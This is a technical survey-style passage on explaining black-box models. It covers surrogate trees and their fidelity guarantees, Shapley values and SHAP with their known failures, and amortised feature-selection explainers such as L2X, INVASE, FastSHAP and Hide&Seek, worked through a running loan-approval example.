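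In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also draw fresh samples at every node, but from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to whole records. This model describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. One cluster might hold applicants with high incomes and little debt and another those with low incomes and large debts, so the samples keep some of the real correlation between income and debt. Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples the tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree may still differ a lot from the black box, because the procedure chooses one question at a time and the tree has a fixed size.

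Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, in all 12 combinations of dataset and black box they tried, though some of the margins were tiny. They also extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them question by question. With 20,000 samples per question, 67% of the questions matched on average, against 25% for an older method.

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have recommended preventive treatment. If so, anyone who used the model to decide who needs prevention would withdraw it from people who were benefiting from it. The same pattern was present in the black box and in the data, but none of the features in that part of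 the tree were among the top 40 by a standard importance score. The black box was a weak predictor. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.24.

### Who the average leaves out

A single fidelity figure can conceal very poor agreement in a small group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the lender's model for 40% of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and for 98% of everyone else:

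0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.951

The lender can truthfully report 95% fidelity. But out of 1,000 applicants, the surrogate disagrees with the model on 30 of the 50 people in the group and 19 of the other 950, so 5% of applicants account for about three-fifths of the disagreements. Even if the surrogate disagreed with the model on everyone in the group, overall fidelity would still be 93%.

*ReasonX* partly remedies this by reporting fidelity for each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree. This works if the group that the tree describes wrongly has a leaf to itself. But in the one-question loan tree, the 20 applicants with low debt and no high income, whom the tree gets wrong, share a leaf with 480 people whom it describes correctly, so the leaf's fidelity is still 96%.

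Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured gaps in fidelity between groups on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They fitted two kinds of global surrogate, small trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. For a neural network that predicts whether law students pass the bar, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 11.5 percentage points below average with the tree and 13.5 points below with the additive model. On the other three datasets, the shortfall was at most 1.5 points. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and training the tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably close the gaps.

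These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check a model for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for each group. At the lender's new branch, the model refuses every debt-free pensioner, but the one-question tree approves them all. A regulator who examined only the tree would conclude that the model approves pensioners more often than anyone else.

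### How many samples bound the disagreement

Even the overall figure is an estimate from a sample. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) adds a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the black box on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the tree matches the black box on every sampled input. A bad tree, one that disagrees on more than a share ε of inputs, matches on m independent samples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. If the learner can choose among |H| trees, the probability that any bad one passes is below |H| × (1 − ε)^m. To keep this under δ, it is enough to have

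m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The theorem that Ozaki and colleagues prove also lets the tree disagree with the black box on a set number of samples.

With two yes-or-no features, only 16 different rules are possible. A tree that matches the lender's model on all of 116 randomly chosen applicants therefore disagrees with it on at most 5% of applicants, with 95% confidence. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible trees. With 22 yes-or-no features, there are about 640 billion ways to fill in a tree three questions deep, but 148 samples are enough to limit disagreement to 20% with 90% confidence (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1). Each further level of questions roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

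The theorem assumes that some tree in the set reproduces the black box exactly, which is a strong assumption when the trees are small and the black box is a large neural network. It also assumes that the samples are independent, and its guarantee covers only the distribution they came from. The one-question loan tree satisfies a 5% bound on past applicants but is wrong for half the applicants at the new branch. Eshbaugh found a milder failure with California house prices. A linear surrogate fitted to districts in the middle 80% by income reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs for those districts, but only 29% for the poorest tenth.

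Ozaki and colleagues applied their method to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in missing words. The models had to supply the pronoun in sentences about people with different occupations. With ε set at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, the method required between 124 and 546 samples, and the trees disagreed with the language models on fewer than 20% of these. The trees contained rules such as predicting a female pronoun for a nurse, consistent with earlier findings of gender bias.

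This guarantee is loose, since it allows the tree to be wrong about one sentence in five. There were only 360 possible sentences, so querying the models on all of them would have given the exact disagreement. The bound becomes useful when there are too many inputs to list. Unlike TREPAN, the method doesn't yet draw extra samples deeper in the tree, which Ozaki and colleagues leave to future work.

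### Fitting the surrogate to the worst case

Some errors stay invisible however many samples a developer draws from the same population. Suppose that every applicant with a high income owned a home and nobody else did. If the black box looked only at home ownership, a surrogate that looked only at income would have 100% fidelity and would name the wrong feature. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an abstract version of this example. Their method, ROPE, looks for a surrogate that still agrees with the black box when the data shifts:

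minimise over E: the maximum over s in S of the average of ℓ(E(x + s), B(x + s))

Here B is the black box, E is the surrogate, x is a record, s is a shift and ℓ measures how much B and E disagree. The set S contains shifts that change a few features by a limited amount. Finding the worst shift for the whole population is hard, so ROPE minimises an upper bound, in which each record gets its own worst shift. For linear surrogates, training repeatedly finds the change to a record that causes the most disagreement, then adjusts the surrogate to reduce that disagreement. For rules, ROPE tries a random sample of shifts.

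Suppose S allows one feature to flip in the loan example. The one-question tree is wrong about people who have low debt but not a high income. Everyone except the 120 people with a high income and high debt is either in that group or one flip away from it, so the tree's fidelity falls from 98% to 12% under ROPE's bound. A two-question tree that approves only people with both a high income and low debt stays at 100%.

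Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted surrogates to a neural network using data from one place and measured their fidelity both there and in another. The data covered defendants on bail in two states, pupils in two school districts and patients in two counties. The researchers compared ROPE with MUSE, an earlier method that produces global rules, and with LIME and SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values), each adapted to give a global explanation by combining several local ones.

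| Explanation | Bail: same / other state | School: same / other district | Health: same / other county |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

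Fidelity fell by at most about 7% for ROPE, including its linear versions, and by 12% to 23% for the other methods. But a single set of ROPE rules had low fidelity to begin with, and on bail in the other state it still agreed with the network less often than LIME or SHAP did. Fitting separate rules to each cluster of similar people worked best, though it gives the reader several models to study. Even those rules disagreed with the network on 22% to 29% of people in the new places.

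A stricter check examines the model's internals. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that make predictions from tables of data, and it sets four tests for a simple rule meant to stand in for such a network. Three compare outputs and accuracy. The fourth requires the rule to still match the network after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule mentions. This test would expose the surrogate that used home ownership in place of income, but someone who can only query the model can't run it.

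### Exact copies and long formulas

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining black boxes with surrogates because any surrogate with less than perfect fidelity is wrong for some inputs. Perfect fidelity is possible for models built from many trees. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that a random forest or a set of boosted trees can be converted into a single tree, of the smallest possible size, that gives the same prediction for every input. The conversion can require heavy computation. Even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The smallest exact tree may also be too large to read, although large forests can be redundant enough for the exact copy to be more compact than the original. *From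 Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) notes this redundancy in its study of attacks that copy a model by querying it.

Large language models can now write global surrogates. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The formulas it wrote to approximate them had an average R-squared of 0.976 against the models' outputs, compared with 0.959 for formulas from an analyst's standard method. Both sets of formulas fit neural networks worst, with R-squared values of 0.941 for GPT-6 Astra's and 0.925 for the analyst's. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42, and Liu and Yang accept that no clinician could read one at a glance.

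Liu and Yang had also planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each of these models three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs, missing only the smallest reversal. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described something real but small, such as a slight jump in risk at a particular age, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A script written to search for the three kinds of planted flaw found all 24. The prompt had told GPT-6 Astra to look for the same three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

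## Shapley values and what they fail to reveal

Any attribution for the loan applicant has to divide the surplus of 0.3 that high income and low debt produce only together. LIME's division depends on the kernel width, and a one-question tree gives all the credit to debt. The Shapley value divides the surplus according to a fixed rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing winnings among cooperating players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output with every feature hidden.

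### Averaging over every order

The calculation starts with all the features hidden, reveals them one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

Two features can be revealed in two orders. With "no" as the baseline for both, revealing income first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, and revealing debt then raises it to 0.9, so income adds 0.3 and debt adds 0.4. Revealing debt first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, and revealing income then raises it to 0.9, so debt adds 0.1 and income adds 0.6. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt. They sum to 0.7, the total change in the score, and each includes half of the 0.3 surplus that appears only when both features are revealed.

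For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are visible, so the second bracket is the change in output when i is also made visible. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

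*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), though other researchers had already explained models with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores are complete, meaning they sum to the full gap. A feature already missing from the input gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall. LIME's narrowest kernel lacks the first property in the loan example, since its coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 sum to 1.0 instead of the full gap.

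This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but the proof takes v as given. Somebody still has to decide how to define the model's output when a feature is hidden.

### The same scores from a regression

Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. With no penalty for complexity, a mask that keeps k of the M features needs the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

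where C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k features. If a mask keeps everything or nothing, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at both ends. This regression is KernelSHAP.

For the loan applicant, it gives

0.2 + 0.45 × (high income) + 0.25 × (low debt)

The surrogate's predictions are correct for people with both advantages or neither, and 0.15 too high for people with only one. LIME with equal weights gave the same two coefficients, as it always does with only two features, but it spread its error over all four masks, so it scored this applicant at 0.825. With three or more features, the coefficients generally differ too.

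The two methods also weight masks differently. LIME gives the most weight to near-copies of the original. KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a mask that hides one feature and a mask that hides all but one. With 30 features, each of these masks gets about 40 million times the weight of a mask that keeps 15. A SHAP score therefore depends heavily on the model's output for records that share almost nothing with the applicant's.

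Computing exact Shapley values for M features requires all 2^M masks, more than a billion for 30 features, so KernelSHAP usually works from a sample. FastSHAP instead trains a network to estimate the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the scores from the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs to small tree-based models with six to ten yes-or-no features. The two feature rankings matched completely on only 3.5% of the inputs, and on about 70% the software put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. A swap between two nearly equal scores counts as much as any other, so these figures don't measure how far off the scores were.

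### What stands in for a hidden feature

Two choices of v are common when the replacement values come from data. Independent replacement draws the hidden features from any past applicant, while conditional replacement draws them only from applicants who share the visible features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025), the independent version is now more widely used because conditional sampling is difficult.

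Either choice changes the starting point from 0.2 to 0.574, the model's average score for past applicants. The applicant's score of 0.9 is 0.326 above that average.

| What replaces a hidden feature | Output with both hidden | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed "no" | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A value from any past applicant | 0.574 | 0.183 | 0.143 |
| A value from past applicants who match on the visible feature | 0.574 | 0.135 | 0.191 |

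All three rows are exact Shapley values for the same applicant and the same model, but the last one ranks debt first. Nearly all past applicants with low debt also had a high income. Once the low debt is known, conditional replacement therefore mostly fills in a high income, and debt gets credit for income's effect on the model's output.

Conditional replacement can give a score to a feature that the model ignores. If the lender's model returned 0.9 for everyone with a high income and 0.2 for everyone else, conditional replacement would give this applicant's debt 0.126 and income 0.154. Independent replacement would correctly give debt zero, but it has the weakness of creating off-distribution inputs, such as people with low debt and no high income.

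Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how badly such inputs can distort SHAP values. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. They construct a model with two features and data that all lie on a ring. The model's output varies with both features around the ring, yet the first feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point. Replacing features independently moves points off the ring, and the model's outputs there cancel the differences that the first feature makes on the ring.

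The paper also proves that the inference works if the scores cover every combination of values that the features take individually, including combinations absent from the data. If a feature scores zero on all of these, the model doesn't depend on it anywhere among them. A similar bound holds for small average scores, and for KernelSHAP's scores, however poorly they approximate the true Shapley values. An analyst can use this result by shuffling each column of the data separately before running KernelSHAP. Shuffling the lender's records would produce about 200 people per 1,000 with low debt and no high income, compared with 20 in the real data. After shuffling, however, a feature may keep a high score only because of people who don't exist.

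### Guessing how the model will respond

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from Shapley values are unsafe: that increasing a feature with a positive score would increase the output, and that changing a feature with a score near zero would do little. The paper introduces the proof with a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues drew the second inference. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

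Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same score it would get from its own function alone.

With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score as f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. The slope at x doesn't come into it. For example, suppose that a model uses only income in euros, that half of past applicants earned €20,000 and half €60,000, and that the applicant earns €40,000. Here are four possible models:

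| Model | Score at €20,000 | Score at €40,000 | Score at €60,000 | Attribution at €40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Falls throughout | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Same as the first from €30,000 to €50,000, lower elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A pay rise of €5,000 would help under the first model, hurt under the second and make no difference under the third, but income has an attribution of zero in all three. The pay rise would have the same effect under the first and last models, yet their attributions differ.

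Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They choose how the model behaves near the input, then change its behaviour further away until the average produces whatever score they want. Linearity ensures that the other features don't interfere. So no rule that uses the feature's score to tell a rising model from a falling one can beat guessing. The rule's worst-case chances of recognising a rising model and of recognising a falling one sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

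The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the feature can vary within that neighbourhood, so it doesn't cover the yes-or-no features of the loan table. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as the set of ordinary neural networks is. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the usual attribution methods give the right answer. The gradient also correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

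The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is not quite accurate, since SHAP satisfies both.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case result matters for models that arise in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 inputs per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by querying the networks on altered copies of each input.

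SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method did much better than guessing. The questions were about small changes to the input, which suits methods that use only the model's behavior near that input, but an applicant who wants to know what to change would ask the same questions.

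As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose answering the question of interest by testing the model directly. In their tests on tabular data, one SHAP explanation could take up to 50,000 queries (500 masks, each filled in from 100 records), while finding out whether to raise or lower a feature took 20 queries.

Testing a model by querying it directly takes many queries when many features can change together. By one estimate, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to check whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This would catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The estimate assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, which an outsider rarely has.

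### Credit for a feature that only removes noise

Direct queries can establish how the model uses a feature, but the feature may be unrelated to the outcome the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) bases its criticism of attribution methods on such features, known as suppressor variables.

Suppose one measurement, X1, is the true signal plus noise, and a second, X2, is the noise alone. X2 is unrelated to the signal, but the best model uses it to recover the signal exactly, by computing X1 − X2. For a linear model with independent replacement, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its average. If both averages are zero, a signal of 1 and noise of 2 make X1 = 3 and X2 = 2, so their Shapley values are 3 and −2. The feature unrelated to the target gets a score two-thirds the size of the score for the feature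 that carries the signal. Conditional replacement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the signal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the scores become 1.25 and −0.25.

In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. LIME, gradients, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can give importance to suppressors such as age too, and so do the coefficients of a linear model simple enough to read in full.

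Haufe and colleagues argue that this undermines most of the reasons people want explanations. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease may see it ranked near the top and reject a sound model. A high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, may only mean that the model is removing that attribute's effect from another feature. Someone looking for a treatment may pick a variable that changes the prediction but can't change the patient's condition. They therefore want researchers to state which question a method is meant to answer, and then test it on data where the right answer is known. They say that for the uses above, a non-zero score should at least imply a statistical association with the target.

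An auditor could reply that the score of −2 describes the model accurately, because the model subtracts X2, and changing X2 while keeping X1 fixed changes the output. Whether X2 is related to the target is a separate question. American credit law is closer to this view, since lenders must disclose a factor that counted against an applicant even if its link to repayment is unclear.

The reply is adequate for someone checking what the model computes, but it doesn't help the doctor, who was using the score to judge whether the model's reasoning made medical sense. Even the claim that the model "uses" X2 is less clear than it looks. If the noise itself changes, X1 and X2 move together and the output stays the same. Editing X2 alone does change the output, but the edited record then describes a case with a different signal.

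### When an irrelevant feature gets the highest score

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection that doesn't depend on the outcome or on sampling error. They consider models small enough to write out in full and call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose that guarantee. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the decision or to change it.

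One of their examples can be restated as a lending decision. A model approves employed people if their salary is high and unemployed people if they have savings. It refuses an employed applicant with a low salary and some savings. Employment and the low salary guarantee the refusal, so savings are irrelevant. If all eight combinations of feature values are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25 for employment, −0.375 for salary and +0.125 for savings. Savings get a nonzero score because the calculation averages over every order in which the features could be revealed. In some orders savings come before employment, when the applicant could still turn out to be unemployed and savings would help.

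The ranking in this case is still reasonable, but Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives an example where it isn't. The model has four yes-or-no features and answers yes only if the fourth is yes and exactly one of the other three is no. When all four are yes, the model answers no, and the first three features guarantee that answer whatever the fourth is. Each of those three scores −0.12, while the irrelevant fourth feature scores 0.17, the largest in magnitude.

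They also checked all 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions of four features. For 62% of the functions, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a larger score than a relevant one. This figure overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. At most about a tenth of the million or so inputs were affected. In models trained on six public datasets of yes-or-no features, the share of inputs with such a misranking ranged from 3% to 59%. The second paper proves that functions of this kind exist for any larger number of features, but it doesn't establish how often a trained model will resemble one. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose in that paper that the NeurIPS conference rejected it in 2023.

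The arithmetic is correct, but there is a dispute about how to interpret the result. Relevance concerns what guarantees this decision, while a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over applicants who may be quite different. In the lending example, +0.125 is correct for savings when employment is unknown, but it is a poor reason to give an applicant whose employment is on the form. The counts also treat every combination of features as equally likely, which is not true of real applicants.

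Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It accepts such criticisms as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have defined exactly what it measures. This objection is reasonable for a developer who treats a SHAP score as a hypothesis and tests it by querying the model, but less so for someone who has only the scores.

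SHAP's critics have not abandoned Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the misrankings to the theory behind SHAP rather than to the software, but still treats Shapley values as fundamentally important. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose keeping Shapley values but changing the definition of the SHAP score. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still call SHAP's use of Shapley values a prime example of a provable lack of rigour, and advocate methods based on logic.

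One possible repair is to set v(S) to one if the visible features guarantee the decision and to zero if they don't. In the lending example, employment and salary would then get ½ each, and savings would get nothing. But these scores can be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that exact Shapley values of the usual kind are quick to calculate for one broad class of logical circuits, which includes decision trees, but that no known algorithm can quickly decide which features are relevant for every circuit in the class. A score that was zero for exactly the irrelevant features would identify the relevant ones, so it can't be quick to compute for the whole class unless such an algorithm exists.

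## Training a network to pick out the important features

LIME and KernelSHAP compute each explanation from scratch, which takes thousands of model queries per input according to Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) in *Learning to Explain*. A lender that used 2,000 queries to explain each of 10,000 refusals would run its model 20 million times, even if most of the applicants were similar. An amortised explainer moves this work into a single training run.

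Errors are harder to notice with an amortised explainer, however. Someone who doubts a LIME explanation can draw more samples and see whether it changes. An amortised explainer returns the same explanation every time for the same applicant, and an explanation based on few similar applicants in training looks the same as one based on many.

### A fixed number of features

The method that Chen and colleagues proposed, L2X, trains two networks together. The selector takes in a record and picks k features, where k is a number the user sets. The predictor sees only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and tries to reproduce the black box's output. Training maximises the average of

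Σ f_y(x) · log g_y(x_S)

where f_y(x) is the probability that the black box gives to outcome y, x_S is the record with only the selected features visible, and g_y is the predictor's probability for the same outcome. Apart from a constant, this average is a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the black box's output, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output.

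For the applicant with a high income and low debt, a perfect predictor given only one feature would return the average score of past applicants who share it. The last column below gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

| Visible features | Predictor's best estimate | KL divergence from the model's 0.9 |
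|---|---|---|
| none | 0.574 | 0.260 |
| high income | 0.82 | 0.025 |
| low debt | 0.876 | 0.003 |
| both | 0.9 | 0 |

With k = 1, L2X should pick low debt, for the same reason that conditional replacement put debt first.

Each feature is either in or out, so a tiny change to the selector's weights usually doesn't change the selection, and gradient descent has no useful gradient. To fix this, L2X uses the Gumbel-softmax trick. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each feature's probability, then rescales the results so that one feature gets a value near one and the others get values near zero. It does this k times with new noise, keeps the largest value for each feature and multiplies the input by the result. Every step has a gradient, so ordinary training works. To explain a new input, L2X drops the noise and returns the k features with the highest scores.

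Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they gave the network only the ten words that L2X had picked, its classification matched the one for the full review 90.8% of the time. Online workers who saw the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the full text. The workers' agreement is evidence of plausibility, since it shows that the words convey a sentiment to people. On images of handwritten threes and eights, four patches out of 49 reproduced 95.8% of the network's classifications.

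L2X did less well when Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) tested it in *Hide&Seek* on artificial data in which the outcome depends on the product of two of the eleven features. It found only 30% of the relevant features. In the original paper, L2X tied for the best result on a very similar problem, though there it was explaining a neural network already fitted to the data.

### Letting the number vary

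L2X gives every applicant the same number of reasons, however many they need. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, removed this restriction. Their method looks for the selection S that minimises

KL(outcome given x ‖ outcome given x_S) + λ · |S|

where |S| is the number of features selected and λ is a penalty for each one. If λ is 0.1, the costs for the same applicant are 0.260 for selecting nothing, 0.125 for income, 0.103 for debt and 0.2 for both, so debt alone is best again. A penalty below 0.003 would make it worth selecting both.

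This objective can produce a blank explanation for someone who was refused a loan. The refused applicant with a high income and high debt scores 0.5, which is close to the average of 0.574. Guessing the average would be about right without knowing any of the applicant's features, so unless λ is below roughly 0.006, the objective favors selecting no features at all.

INVASE trains its selector by reinforcement learning, with three networks. The selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept, and a series of independent coin flips produces the mask. The predictor guesses the outcome from the kept features, and the baseline network guesses it from the whole record. ("Baseline" here means a yardstick for the reward, not a replacement value.) For a classifier, the reward for a mask is

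log(predictor's probability of the true outcome) − log(baseline's probability of it) − λ · |S|

If the applicant repaid, keeping only debt gives a reward of log 0.876 − log 0.9 − 0.1, or about −0.13, while keeping only income gives about −0.19, so the selector shifts towards masks like the first. The baseline network's prediction is the same for every mask, so it doesn't affect which mask gets the highest reward. Including it makes the rewards less noisy, because a mask no longer gets a low reward just because the applicant was hard to predict. Training one network to choose actions while others evaluate them is called actor-critic training.

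The "true outcome" in that formula is whether the applicant repaid. Trained this way, INVASE finds the features that predict repayment, which may differ from those a particular lender's model uses. To explain the model, the developer has to replace the recorded outcomes with the model's outputs.

Zhong and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware INVASE*, added an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. On breast cancer data, referring the most uncertain 20% of cases to a doctor removed almost all the errors, assuming the doctor is always right. However, the estimate doesn't measure whether the selected features are the right ones.

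INVASE learns by trial and error, which is slow. When Ellinson and colleagues trained several selectors on 10,000 artificial records and had them explain another 10,000, INVASE took an hour and 19 minutes and L2X took three seconds. But INVASE found between 83% and 100% of the relevant features across six tasks, while L2X found 30% to 75%. Both methods train the selector and predictor together, so the selector can pass information about the answer to the predictor through its choice of features, a flaw called encoding.

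Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues propose, trains both networks together without reinforcement learning. Instead of keeping or hiding a feature, it blends the real value with one drawn at random from the data:

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

Here x is the feature's real value, x̂ is the random one, and m is a number between zero and one that the selector outputs. Because m can change gradually, gradients can pass through it. The loss includes a penalty on the average m. This penalty starts at zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to use fewer features. Hide&Seek took five seconds on the artificial records and found at least 97% of the relevant features in every task.

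Hide&Seek's results were more mixed on real features. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card holders, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated, and invented the outcomes so they would know which features mattered. In the three tasks where the relevant features depended on the cardholder's age, Hide&Seek had median F1 scores of 71 to 81 out of 100, compared with 57 to 74 for INVASE. On one of the simpler tasks, though, INVASE scored 100 and Hide&Seek scored 67. The methods were equally accurate at predicting which cardholders had actually defaulted, but their selections can't be scored on that task because nobody knows which features are the right ones.

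### Learning Shapley values without being shown any

A selector's output is mainly a list of features to keep. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output Shapley values instead. The obvious approach would be to calculate exact Shapley values for thousands of inputs and train on them, but that is the very calculation the network is meant to avoid. FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression as its training loss, which is the average of

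[v(s) − v(0) − Σ sᵢ · φᵢ(x)]²

In this formula, s is a random mask, v(s) is the model's output with only the features in s visible, v(0) is its output with everything hidden, and φᵢ(x) is the network's score for feature i. Each training step picks an input and some masks, then adjusts the network so that the scores of the visible features add up to something closer to v(s) − v(0). KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all inputs, so what the network learns from one applicant helps with similar ones.

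The loss needs a correction to make the scores add up to the full gap. With "no" as the baseline, a network trained only on masks that reveal one feature would learn 0.3 for income and 0.1 for debt, which together fall 0.3 short. FastSHAP splits the shortfall equally, adding 0.15 to each score, which gives the exact Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.25. Jethani and colleagues prove that with more features, the correction always brings the scores closer to the true values. They also prove that a flexible enough network, trained with enough data and made to produce scores that add up to the full gap, learns the values exactly. They left the correction out of their image experiments, where it made no visible difference to quality, so the scores for those images are not guaranteed to add up to it.

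FastSHAP works with any method of filling in hidden features. By default, it trains a helper network to reproduce the black box's output from masked records, which approximates conditional replacement and needs only one query per mask. As with conditional replacement, the resulting scores can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to get as close to the true Shapley values as FastSHAP did in one pass. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500. For 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, FastSHAP took about two seconds and KernelSHAP took seven and a half hours. Training FastSHAP took eleven and a half hours, so it would save time overall only after about 1,500 images. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) adapts the same loss to estimate how much each training example contributed to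 a model's predictions.

These accuracy figures measure how close the estimates are to the true Shapley values. If Shapley values don't answer the applicant's question well, FastSHAP's estimates won't either, although they are faster to compute.

### FEX: masks as actions

FEX (Fast EXplanation) also trains a network to score every feature, but it uses reinforcement learning and doesn't aim at Shapley values. Pan, Moniz and Chawla presented it in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (IJCAI 2025). They argue that amortised methods such as FastSHAP treat another method's explanations as the truth and so can't improve on them. This is only partly fair, because FastSHAP isn't trained on finished SHAP explanations, though Shapley values are still its target.

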